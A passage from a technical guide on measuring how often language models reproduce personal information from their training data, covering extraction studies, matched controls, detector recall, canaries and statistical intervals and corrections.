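Planting addresses, as Borkar and colleagues did, makes the lookup simple because the researchers have a complete list of what they inserted. But the list doesn't cover the model's original training data, so if the model repeats an address from that data, the lookup will count it as invented.

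When a developer keeps its training data secret, researchers can search a large public collection of web text instead, as Aerni and colleagues did for chat models. A match shows that an address is on the web, where the developer may have collected it, but not that the model was trained on it. If there is no match, the model could have invented the address or learned it from a page that isn't in the collection.

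### Completing addresses from the training data

Even when an email address is known to be in the training data, the model may have guessed it from a pattern such as first name, dot, last name. A correct guess still exposes the address's owner, but a claim that the model memorized the address needs more evidence.

Two studies have tested how often models can complete personal information from the text before it, and their results seem to conflict. Subramani and colleagues used 483 pieces of personal information that they had confirmed by hand in the Pile. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text directly before each piece and used greedy decoding. Pythia 6.9B completed 13.6% of the pieces exactly.

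| Type | Instances | Completed by Pythia 160M | Completed by Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The phone number results are based on very few cases. For the larger model, these cases are two numbers out of 61 and four out of 81.

Subramani and colleagues also report a score for partial matches, which is 1 for an exact copy and falls with each character that would have to change. This score is a poor measure of memorization because it can be high even when the output is a different person's address. For example, the score is 0.8 if the correct answer is jane.doe@example.com and the model outputs sam.roe@example.com.

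Luo and colleagues concluded that models memorize very little personal information. They gave three multilingual models the 100 tokens before each of about 49,000 email addresses in 32 languages. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, completed 527 addresses (1.08%). It also completed 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. For an answer $s$ and a prompt $p$, the overlap is

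$$c(s,p)=\frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}.$$

The calculation ignores case and punctuation. For an email address, it drops endings such as ".com", scores the username and the domain separately, and averages the two scores, weighted by length. If the prompt is "Contact Jane Doe at Example Ltd", the overlap is 1 for jane.doe@example.com, 0.91 for jdoe@example.com and 0.17 for kitty77@gmail.com.

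For mGPT3-13B, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

They also tested six short prompt templates built around a person's name. Three gave only the name, as in "The email of Jane Doe is", and three also gave the person's phone number. With templates in each person's own language, mGPT3-13B gave 172 correct answers across all six. These answers look much more like guesses than memorized addresses, because 143 were Gmail addresses with usernames made up almost entirely of the person's name, and only three of the correct addresses were also among those the model completed from the original text.

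### Why the two studies disagree

Before any control for overlap, mGPT3-13B completed about 1% of email addresses and Pythia 6.9B completed nearly 20%, so controlling for overlap explains only a small part of the difference. Language doesn't explain it either, since mGPT3-13B also completed about 1% of addresses from English pages (21 of 2,000).

The models and their training data probably matter more. The mGPT3 models learned from web pages in 61 languages. Pythia's training data included the Enron emails, in which the same signatures appear many times. Luo and colleagues also chose passages with an email address, a phone number and a name that clearly belonged with them, while Subramani and colleagues drew from five kinds of text. Neither sample represents all the addresses in its source.

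Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on Enron addresses. They report 333 correct completions and a rate of 0.95%, but the rate may be ten times too low, which would bring the result closer to the Pythia one. Their test with names alone on the same data produced 28 correct addresses and a rate of 0.21%, which implies about 13,300 prompts. They used four templates, so this means about 3,333 addresses, the same number that Ruzzetti and colleagues used in the study Luo and colleagues were reproducing. If the completion test used those addresses too, its rate is 10%, and the 333 correct answers would fit well with the 353 that Ruzzetti and colleagues found using 50-token prefixes.

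Excluding prompts with a high overlap probably also excludes real memorization. In the example above, jane@example.com would have an overlap of 1, just like jane.doe@example.com, and jdoe@example.com would come close. The prompt contains the pieces of all three, but only one is Jane's address, and a model might output the right one because it has memorized it. Names and company names tend to come just before email addresses on ordinary contact pages, so the filter removes many of the pages from which a model is likely to have memorized an address.

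A second test by Luo and colleagues is more convincing because it avoids this problem. They collected 16,826 examples in the same way and removed any whose email address appeared in the training data. At every level of overlap, the models completed these unseen addresses about as often as the ones from the training data. Correct completions by the mGPT models are therefore hardly any evidence of memorization.

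Developers often train on only part of a large collection, which may weaken this comparison. If the mGPT models were not trained on many of the sampled pages, the two rates would be similar even if the models had memorized much of the rest.

The result doesn't apply to models trained on the Pile. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1.4% of the Enron phone numbers that occurred once in the training data, compared with 26.3% of those that occurred at least 46 times. A name reveals almost nothing about a phone number, so guessing from names can't explain this difference. The models may still have guessed some of the numbers, because a company's lines often share their first six digits. If 2,000 of the 10,000 possible numbers with the same first six digits were on the list, a random four-digit ending would match one of them one time in five.

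The 19.6% from Subramani and colleagues is therefore best read as the rate at which Pythia 6.9B completes the email addresses in that sample. The share it completed from memory could be lower, and measuring the difference would require a comparison with addresses that weren't in the training data.

Guessing and memorization can also be hard to separate in a single case. Borkar and colleagues saved their models at regular intervals during training. They found 177 addresses that a model did not produce right after training on them but did produce later. When they repeated the later stage of training without any text that contained the names in those addresses, all but ten of the addresses stopped appearing.

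Every address was in the training data, but the models mostly wrote them only after training on text with similar names. This later text might have helped a model guess an address, or made a partly memorized address more probable. Some of the addresses might also have disappeared after any change to the training text. When the researchers replaced the later text with entirely different text, the four addresses they tested became extractable in only about 36% of trials.

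### Comparing seen and unseen text

Cooper and colleagues describe a general method for separating memorization from prediction, which they call a matched comparison. It uses non-member controls, which are strings that were not in the training data, to work out how high a string's probability must be to count as evidence of memorization.

1. Choose the candidates, which are the strings to test.
2. Collect $N$ controls $W_1,\dots,W_N$ that resemble the candidates but were not in the training data.
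3. Score the candidates and controls in exactly the same way, for example by the probability of each string after its own prefix.
4. Choose an acceptable false positive rate $\alpha$ before looking at the scores.
5. For each candidate $s$, calculate

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+|\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}$$

and claim memorization only if $\hat p(s)\le\alpha$.

The fraction is small when few controls score as high as the candidate. Suppose a researcher has 999 control addresses, and the model gives a candidate address a probability of 2%. If four controls have a probability of at least 2%, then

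$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+4}{999+1}=0.005.$$

The candidate passes at a false positive rate of 1%, which requires a score above the tenth-highest control, but fails at 0.1%, which requires a score above all 999 controls. With only 99 controls, the smallest possible result is 1/100, so no candidate could pass at 0.1%.

An unseen candidate drawn in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it passes with a probability of at most $\alpha$. This limit applies to each candidate separately. If a researcher tested 10,000 unseen addresses at $\alpha = 0.1\%$, about ten could pass by chance. A string that fails the test may still have been memorized, since another prompt might make it much more probable.

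Cooper and colleagues show that the comparison works even when the prompt contains the answer. They told the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the old passages and 70.6% of the new ones exactly. Someone who saw only the first figure could mistake copying from the prompt for a very high rate of memorization.

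Their main experiment used the base version of the model. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated from 2021 to 2023, all in the training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones, as reported earlier. For 50-token endings, it reproduced 0.04% of the unseen ones and 0.74% of the seen ones.

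They also scored the endings by their probability under top-k sampling with k = 40 and chose a threshold with a false positive rate of about 0.1%. To estimate the share of passages the model had memorized, they subtracted this rate from the share of seen passages that scored above the threshold.

| Length of ending | Probability threshold | Estimated share memorized |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 0.95 | 1.06% |
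| 50 tokens | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The test counted a ten-token ending as evidence of memorization only if the model was almost certain to produce it, while a 50-token ending needed a probability of only about 1 in 110,000. The model reproduced many more of the short endings, but the test found clear evidence of memorization for more of the long ones.

Email addresses need a threshold of their own, which has to come from controls that are also email addresses.

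### Building controls for email addresses

The best controls are addresses that researchers set aside at random before training. They come from the same source as the training addresses, so they have the same mix of domains, formats and names.

Borkar and colleagues ran the same prompts through their models before fine-tuning to confirm that the models did not already produce the Enron addresses. This check is useful, but it only tests the original model. Fine-tuning may teach the model how Enron forms its addresses, which could let it guess some of them. To measure guessing, researchers need to test the fine-tuned model on addresses it hasn't seen.

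Their experiment with ten models contains suitable controls. They shuffled the addresses and fine-tuned the first model on 10% of them, the second on 20%, and so on. The first model's fine-tuning text therefore left out a random 90% of the addresses. Any of those it writes must be guesses or come from its original training data. The controls would also help explain why addresses in the first 10% became up to 7.5 times as easy to extract when the training text also contained all the others. The extra addresses may have increased memorization or taught the model more about the format.

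For a run with random web prompts, the simplest check compares how many addresses the model writes from two lists of equal size, one in its training data and one kept out of it. In the earlier invented run, the model wrote 40 of the 10,000 addresses in its training data. Suppose the researchers had kept another 10,000 addresses from the same source out of the training data, and the model wrote six of them. Guessing would then account for about six of the 40, so the estimate of memorization would be about 34. The comparison doesn't show which of the 40 were guesses.

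Setting addresses aside is impossible once someone else has trained the model. Researchers can instead look for people who joined the same organizations after the training data was collected, and search the training data to make sure that their addresses aren't in it. Each control should resemble a training address in several ways:

- The domain should be the same, because a model may know one company's format and not another's.
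- The username should have the same format, since first.last is easier to guess than a nickname with numbers.
- The name should be about as common, because models write common names more often.
- The text before the address should give similar information, such as a name and job title.

Ronaghi and colleagues used this kind of matching to study diagnoses, which a model can reveal in words that appear nowhere in a patient's notes. For each of six diagnoses, they selected 200 patients who had it and 200 who did not, and the training data included the notes of 100 patients from each set. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. If the model's outputs reveal the diagnosis more accurately for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it, the difference is evidence that training on those patients' notes exposed their diagnoses.

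Poorly matched controls can bias the test in either direction. For example, if the candidates are first.last addresses at one company and the controls are random Gmail nicknames, the controls will be too hard to guess. The threshold will then be too low, and the test will count ordinary guesses as memorization.

Controls that were in the training data without the researchers knowing make the estimate of memorization too low. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages contained text from before the cutoff. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold. An employee who seems new may likewise have an old address on a conference page, so the search has to cover all of the training data, not just the company's own site.

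The choice of prompt can also make the comparison unfair. Suppose a random snippet leads the model to write a verified address, and the researcher then compares the probability of that address with those of the controls after the same snippet. The address has an advantage because the researcher picked the snippet for having produced it. A fairer test draws a new set of prompts and scores both the address and the controls on all of them.

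## Finding what the count misses

A matched comparison limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorization, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it gives no information about false negatives. A count can be too low because the model never writes a memorized address during the run, or because it writes the address and the software fails to count it.

Failing to count an address that the model wrote is always an error. Leaving out an address that the model memorized but never wrote is an error if researchers want to know which addresses the model has memorized. It is not an error if they want to measure the share of outputs that contain an address under specific conditions, such as random web prompts and top-k sampling, and the address never appears under those conditions.

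### Prompts, decoding and output length

Random web prompts may never include the context in which the model would write a particular address. One sign that a run is missing addresses is that new prompts keep producing new ones. Suppose each half of the earlier hypothetical run produces 25 distinct addresses, and only 10 appear in both halves. Each half missed 15 of the 40 addresses found in the whole run, so the whole run probably missed many others.

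To measure this loss, researchers can take a random sample of the addresses the run missed and prompt the model with the true prefix of each one. The prefix has to be long enough. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B's answers became less similar to the correct ones as they shortened the prefix from 80 tokens to 10.

Decoding can hide an address that the model is fairly likely to write. This is happening when an address turns up in some samples from a prompt but not in others, or not in the greedy output. Repeated sampling on a subset of the prompts measures how many addresses the count misses this way, but it can take many samples. If an address has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

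Outputs may also be too short. If addresses still appear at a steady rate near the end, longer outputs would contain more of them. Researchers can extend a few hundred outputs from 256 to 1,024 tokens and record where each address starts.

When the prompt is the actual start of a training document, generating a longer continuation reveals little additional copying. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave the medical model Meditron 7B the first 50 tokens of clinical guidelines from its training data and had it generate up to 500 more. In 10.5% of cases it copied at least 30 tokens in a row, and about four-fifths of this copying was in the first 100 tokens.

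### Searching harder also finds more guesses

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on private German hospital letters. The letters contained people's names, but the researchers masked all names in the text the model learned to write. They tried several ways to extract the names from the model, before and after fine-tuning.

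| Test | Distinct names, original model | Distinct names, fine-tuned model |
|---|---:|---:|
| True prefix, greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |
| True prefix, 32 samples | 37 | 46 |
| True prefix plus the first letter of the name, greedy decoding | 15 | 15 |
| True prefix, counting any name in the dataset | 719 | 1,334 |
| "Data recovery" prompt, counting any name in the dataset | 17,282 | 17,725 |

In the "data recovery" prompt, Szep and colleagues told the model that it had seen the text in training and asked it to recover the original continuation. They conclude from the large increase in matching names that prompting with the true prefix alone greatly underestimates memorization. But the original model, which had never seen the letters, produced almost as many names. Most of these matches are probably common names or names the model copied from the prompt.

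Only the fourth row shows a large difference between the two models, and that difference is unreliable. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, two of the five fine-tuned models produced fewer distinct names than the original.

Cooper and colleagues found the same problem with a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation, but also something Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. Researchers who try harder to extract missed values therefore need to put the same effort into extracting controls.

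### Formats that the detector misses

A phrase such as "email me at" or "Tel." with no match after it suggests that the detector missed something. The omission may result from a deliberate choice. When Luo and colleagues collected phone numbers from web pages, they accepted only those with a plus sign and a country code, which removed many false alarms but also excluded every number written in a national format. Their email pattern allows at most five letters after the last dot, so it would shorten jane@studio.online to jane@studio.onlin.

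A detector can be especially misleading if the developer has already used it to clean the training data. Subramani and colleagues note that the creators of Dolma, the training data for the OLMo models, used WIMBD's patterns to find and anonymize personal information. If researchers search an OLMo model's outputs with the same patterns, they will be looking for the formats the cleaning was most likely to remove, so a count near zero would be weak evidence that the model repeats no personal information.

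The most direct test is to read outputs in which the detector found nothing, but reading a random sample of them is inefficient. Suppose 24,000 of the 25,000 outputs have no match, and a researcher reads 500 of these and finds no addresses. The true share with addresses could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about 140 outputs, which is more than twice the 60 in the original count.

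It is better to start with outputs that contain an at sign, a word such as "email" or "phone", or at least seven digits, and then read a random sample of the rest.

A second detector, particularly one that uses context, also helps estimate how many addresses the regular expression misses. If it finds 50 real addresses and the regular expression finds 45 of them, the regular expression's estimated recall is 90%. This estimate is too high if both detectors tend to miss the same formats.

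### What reviewers found in medical outputs

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 patient records from the Yale New Haven Health System and searched 10,000 of its outputs with an automatic detector that had an F1 score above 0.956 on a standard test set. Reviewers manually checked every match against the patient's record and confirmed 3,192 instances of protected health information, the US legal term for health data that can identify someone. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

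The reviewers also read 200 outputs for anything the detector had missed.

| Type of information | Instances | How the study classes it |
|---|---:|---|
| Genders | 23 | Protected, missed by the detector |
| Dates and ages | 5 | Protected, missed by the detector |
| Locations | 2 | Protected, missed by the detector |
| Laboratory findings and medications | 36 | Sensitive, outside the definition |
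| Family details | 34 | Sensitive, outside the definition |
| Substance use and other abuse history | 19 | Sensitive, outside the definition |
| Hospitals and physicians | 9 | Sensitive, outside the definition |

The detector therefore missed 30 instances of protected information, but this number depends heavily on the definition. Gender is not one of the 18 identifiers in the US privacy rule that the study cites, so the detector may never have been meant to find it. Without genders, there were seven misses. However, the study's stated definition includes the names of hospitals and clinicians, which the table classes as unprotected. Counting these nine details as well as the genders would bring the total to 39.

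To calculate recall from these misses, we would also need the number of instances the detector found in the same 200 outputs. It would have found about 64 at its average rate for all 10,000 outputs, which would make its recall 68% counting genders and 90% without them. The real figures are probably higher, because the researchers chose the 200 from outputs that clearly overlapped with the original records, and these probably contained more detectable information than average. For the same reason, multiplying the 30 misses by 50 would not give a good estimate of the misses in all 10,000 outputs.

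The 98 details outside the definition come to about one for every two outputs. Even a perfect detector of names and dates would have missed most of them. Studies of general training data have the same gap. *What's In My Big Data?* acknowledges that its researchers "only identify a small proportion of potential personal information". The best way to find unexpected types of personal information is to read some outputs without a fixed list of what to look for. A report should also state which types the researchers searched for, so that readers don't assume the others were absent.

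### Near copies

Exact matching can miss a detail that still identifies someone. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorized text when they allowed approximate matches. For personal information, how much difference to allow depends on the type. Szep and colleagues used these rules for their hospital documents:

| Type | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Names and postal addresses | At least 90% similarity |
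| Phone numbers and postcodes | The same digits, ignoring all other characters |
| Email addresses and websites | An exact match |

A phone number with one wrong digit out of ten is 90% similar to the correct number but does not identify the right person, whereas a name or street misspelled to a similar degree still can.

Even for names, a 90% similarity threshold produces both false matches and missed matches. "Stefanie Meier" and "Stefanie Maier" are 93% similar but may be two people, while "K. Smith" is well under 90% similar to "Kate Smith" even though both may refer to the same person.

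If exact matching misses near copies, many unmatched values will differ by one or two characters from an entry in the reference set. Researchers can find the closest entry to each unmatched value and check the pairs by hand. They should repeat this with the same number of control values, because a large reference set will contain some close matches by chance.

It is best to count partial matches separately from full ones. Subramani and colleagues found that models were five times as likely to reproduce a phone number's area code as the whole number. An area code can reveal where someone lives, but a model can often guess it from a city named in the prompt.

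### Values missing from the reference set

If the reference set is incomplete, the lookup will treat some real values as invented. When Makhlouf and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B, an average run produced about 1,605 email-like strings that were not on the list of Enron addresses. If 5% of them appear elsewhere in the Pile, the model repeated about 80 more addresses, and the count should be about 107 instead of 27. Researchers could check this by searching the whole training set for a random sample of 200 unmatched strings.

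Some values are missing from the list only in one particular format. Szep and colleagues built their list of personal information with regular expressions and a language model, then reviewed it by hand. Nearly all the values they had missed were already on the list in a slightly different form. Standardizing formats before the lookup, as described earlier, should recover many of these.

### Planting known values

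Researchers can test the detector and the lookup together by inserting known values into the outputs. For example, they could add 200 addresses from the training data to outputs that have none, in the formats the model uses. If the software verifies 171 of them, its combined recall is 85.5%. The 200 addresses should come from training pages that people have read, because researchers can't find what the reference set lacks by testing with addresses from that set.

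Planting values, known as canaries, in the training data tests the prompts and decoding as well. The Enron addresses that Borkar and colleagues inserted into Wikipedia articles were canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses whole emails, some of them written by a language model to resemble the Enron archive. The model was instructed to leave out smartphones, Slack and Zoom, and to include interesting details that would probably make each email unique.

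If true prefixes and repeated sampling extract 50 planted addresses, and a run with random prompts finds only five of them, that run has missed 90% of the extractable ones. This percentage may not apply to ordinary addresses. Planted addresses may be harder to memorize because the text around them is unrelated, or easier because they are unusual.

### From 60 counted outputs to about 70

In the invented run, 60 outputs contained a verified address. Suppose the detector finds the address in 90% of the outputs that have one from the training data, and the lookup confirms 95% of the addresses it receives. The estimated number of outputs with such an address is then

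$$\frac{60}{0.90\times0.95}\approx70,$$

or 0.28% of the 25,000 outputs instead of 0.24%. This corrects only for addresses that the model wrote during the run. Any loss from the prompts or decoding is additional.

Multiplying the two rates is correct if researchers measured the 95% on addresses the detector had found, since the lookup receives only those. If they measured both rates on the same complete set of addresses, multiplying assumes that an address missed at one step is no more likely to be missed at the other. That assumption often fails when researchers use the same pattern to search the outputs and to build the reference set, because both steps then miss the same unusual formats.

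The assumption makes little difference when the rates are this high, because the combined recall must be between 85% and 90%, which gives 67 to 71 outputs. If each step found only 60%, multiplying the rates would lead to an estimate of 167 outputs, but the true number could be from 100 to 300.

The calculation also assumes that all 60 counted outputs are correct and that each output has only one address. If an output has two addresses and the software misses each one independently, it has a 98% chance of verifying at least one. The same correction does not apply to the 40 distinct addresses, because an address that appears in many outputs only has to be found once.

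### When missed values make a result too high

Borkar and colleagues write that false negatives "would only underestimate" how much personal information their models repeat. This is correct for their count of verified addresses, if readers treat it as a minimum, because missing an address can only lower the count, which was 283 for their main model.

A count of format matches can be too high because it includes invented addresses. Even if the pattern had missed half of the real addresses that GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote, the count of 1,632 email-like strings would probably still be far too high.

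False negatives can also make a percentage too high. Suppose the training data contains 11,000 email addresses, but the detector misses 1,000 of them because they are written like "sam AT example DOT com". If the model repeats 40 of the others and none of the disguised ones, the reported share is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.40%, when the correct share is 40 out of 11,000, or 0.36%.

Missed cases can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose model A writes addresses from its training data in 100 outputs and model B in 80. If the software finds 60% of model A's and 90% of model B's, the counts are 60 and 72, and model B wrongly appears to repeat more. This could happen if model A more often writes addresses in a format that the software's search pattern misses.

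Cooper and colleagues show that the error from exact matching can grow or shrink as models get bigger. For *The Great Gatsby*, requiring an exact match would miss 32% of the passages that count as extractable from Llama 2 7B when small changes are allowed, and 37% for Llama 2 70B. But for Pythia models on Enron emails, exact copies make up a much larger share of the extraction probability in bigger models, so exact matching understates extraction more for the smaller ones. Researchers who compare models should therefore measure recall separately on each model's outputs.

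## Calculating an estimate and its uncertainty

The invented run used 25,000 prompts from Common Crawl, with one output each. The software verified an address in 60 outputs (0.24%), and there were 40 distinct addresses among them. Another 25,000 prompts from the same source would probably give a slightly different count, so the rate needs an interval around it.

### An interval for the rate

If $k$ of $N$ outputs contain a verified address, the observed rate is $\hat p=k/N$, and the simplest 95% interval is

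$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}=0.24\%\pm0.06\%.$$

This formula assumes that the error in $\hat p$ follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are few hits. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Cooper and colleagues use for their memorization rates, is also valid but tends to be a little wider than necessary. The table compares three methods for 25,000 outputs.

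| Interval | 60 hits | 3 hits | No hits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.18% to 0.30% | −0.002% to 0.026% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.19% to 0.31% | 0.004% to 0.035% | 0% to 0.015% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.18% to 0.31% | 0.002% to 0.035% | 0% to 0.015% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for 60 hits. For three hits, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and for no hits it implies that the rate is certainly zero.

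### Outputs that share a prompt or a document

All three methods assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the researchers had instead drawn 2,500 prompts and sampled ten outputs from each, and the 60 hits came from 15 prompts, with four hits each. The formulas would give the same intervals, even though the hits came from 15 prompts rather than 60.

Survey researchers measure this loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the usual formula:

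$$1+\rho(\bar n-1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of outputs per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. In this example, if one output contains an address, three of the other nine from the same prompt do too, so $\rho$ is about 1/3 and the design effect is about 4. The standard error doubles, and the 25,000 outputs are only as informative as 6,250 independent ones.

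Researchers don't have to estimate $\rho$ to get a correct interval. They can use a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies:

1. Group the outputs by prompt.
2. Draw 2,500 prompts at random from the original 2,500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Keep all ten outputs of every prompt drawn, and calculate the share that contain a verified address.
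4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Here, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups gives an interval of about 0.13% to 0.37%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this method.

Prompts from the same document can also be related. For example, a staff directory might supply 20 prompts that all lead the model to write addresses from one company. Related prompts like these should be rare when researchers draw 25,000 prompts from all of Common Crawl, but they are more likely when the source is small or when researchers deliberately take many prompts from pages with contact details. In those cases, researchers should resample whole documents, keeping all of each document's prompts and outputs together.

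The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard errors three times as large.

Resampling works poorly when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, but even 2,500 may be too few if only 15 contain a hit. If there are no hits, every resample gives an estimate of zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, standard errors adjusted for grouping were also unreliable in small samples. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own rate did better.

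For the same amount of computing, drawing more prompts reduces the variance more than sampling each prompt more often. Miller divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation in the answers, and extra samples reduce only the second part. With $\rho=1/3$ and 2,500 prompts, going from one sample per prompt to ten reduces the variance by 60%, while using the same computing for ten times as many prompts reduces it by 90%.

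### Variation between seeds

A few seeds give only a rough idea of how much a result varies by chance. For $m$ seeds whose results have a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $t\,s/\sqrt m$, where $t$ depends on $m$. The interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side with three seeds ($t = 4.30$), but only about 0.7 with ten ($t = 2.26$).

The table shows some counts of distinct verified values per run from the three-seed experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues.

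| Model and prompt | Type | Mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-J, blank header | Email addresses | 374 ± 75 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, targeted sentence | Email addresses | 27 ± 9 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, targeted sentence | Phone numbers | 15 ± 10 |
| Pythia 410M, targeted sentence | Email addresses | 3 ± 6 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, real text | Phone numbers | 5 ± 12 |

The last two intervals go below zero, which is impossible for a count. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that intervals from three seeds are wide and warn readers not to treat them as a significance test. Ten seeds with the same spread would have narrowed the GPT-J interval from ±75 to about ±22. With only three seeds, printing all three counts is more informative.

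An interval over seeds covers only the variation caused by the seeds, so if the prompts stay the same, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The blank-header runs used only four headers, and the ±75 shows how much the count varies for those four. A fifth header could give a count well outside that range.

If the invented run were repeated with new prompts, chance alone would make the number of hits vary by about 8 (the square root of 60). Counts of 52 and 68 in two further runs would be unsurprising, but a count of 120 would suggest that something else had changed, such as the software settings.

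### What a zero means

Suppose the run had produced no verified addresses. The true rate could still be above zero, and the upper limit $\theta$ is the rate at which a run of this size would have a 5% chance of finding nothing:

$$(1-\theta)^N=0.05,\qquad \theta=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. For 25,000 outputs, the limit is 0.012%, so a million outputs from the same model could include up to 120 with an address. The 0.015% in the earlier table is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

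*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. A test that finds no repeated addresses needs the same check. If the detector and lookup together have a recall of 85.5%, as in an earlier example, the limit rises to 0.012% / 0.855 = 0.014%.

Finding no cases still limits the true rate if the detector's recall is known. With a recall of 20%, for example, a zero in 25,000 outputs limits the rate to about 0.06%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of other models' mistakes. The judge found only about a fifth of the known kinds of mistake and flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a measured rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is correct only if nobody has measured the recall, or if the recall comes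 from a different kind of output.

### How many prompts to use

The same reasoning gives the number of prompts required to find a rare event. For a 95% chance of at least one hit at a true rate of $\theta$, researchers need

$$N\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\theta)}.$$

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one address requires 29,956 prompts. The hypothetical run of 25,000 prompts would have a 92% chance. A recall of 85.5% raises the requirement to about 35,000 prompts.

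Measuring how often a model repeats personal information takes many more prompts than detecting that it does so at all. The 95% margin of error, relative to the estimate, depends mainly on the number of hits, $k$, and is roughly $1.96/\sqrt k$. With 60 hits, the margin is about 25% of the estimate in either direction. Reducing it to 20% takes about 96 hits.

| True rate | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Prompts to measure the rate to within 20% |
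|---|---:|---:|
| 0.24% | 1,247 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 9,600,000 |

These numbers assume one output per prompt and a perfect detector.

### Correcting for detector errors

The earlier estimate of about 70 outputs allowed for missed addresses but assumed all 60 hits were correct. Some hits could be wrong, for example because they are placeholders or match text inside a longer address.

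The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests, handles both kinds of error. It uses the sensitivity $Se$, another name for recall, and the specificity $Sp$, which here is the share of outputs without a genuine address that the software correctly leaves out of the count. If the true rate is $\pi$, the expected observed rate is

$$p=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi).$$

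The first term is the correct hits and the second is the false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

With an observed rate of 0.24%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.0024-0.0005}{0.8995}=0.21\%.$$

A specificity of 0.9995 implies about 12 false alarms in 25,000 outputs. A specificity of 0.9976 implies 60, which is the whole count, so the corrected rate would be zero. Sensitivity matters far less. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8, with the specificity at 0.9995, raises the corrected rate only from 0.21% to 0.24%.

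Specificity matters so much because the event is rare. Nearly all of the 25,000 outputs have no address from the training data, so there are nearly 25,000 opportunities for a false alarm and only about 60 for a miss. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}.$$

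For a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.9995, false positives and missed addresses cancel out on average when the true rate is 0.5%. Below that rate, the uncorrected figure will on average be too high, even though the software misses one address in ten.

For example, a well-known early study estimated what share of people in Santa Clara County, California, had antibodies to the coronavirus. Its updated estimate was 1.2% before weighting for demographics, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports a reanalysis that gave an interval of 0% to 2.1%. The reanalysis estimated the test's specificity at 99.5%, but the specificity could have been as low as 98.8%, in which case about 1.2% of the people tested would have been false positives.

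### Uncertainty in the correction

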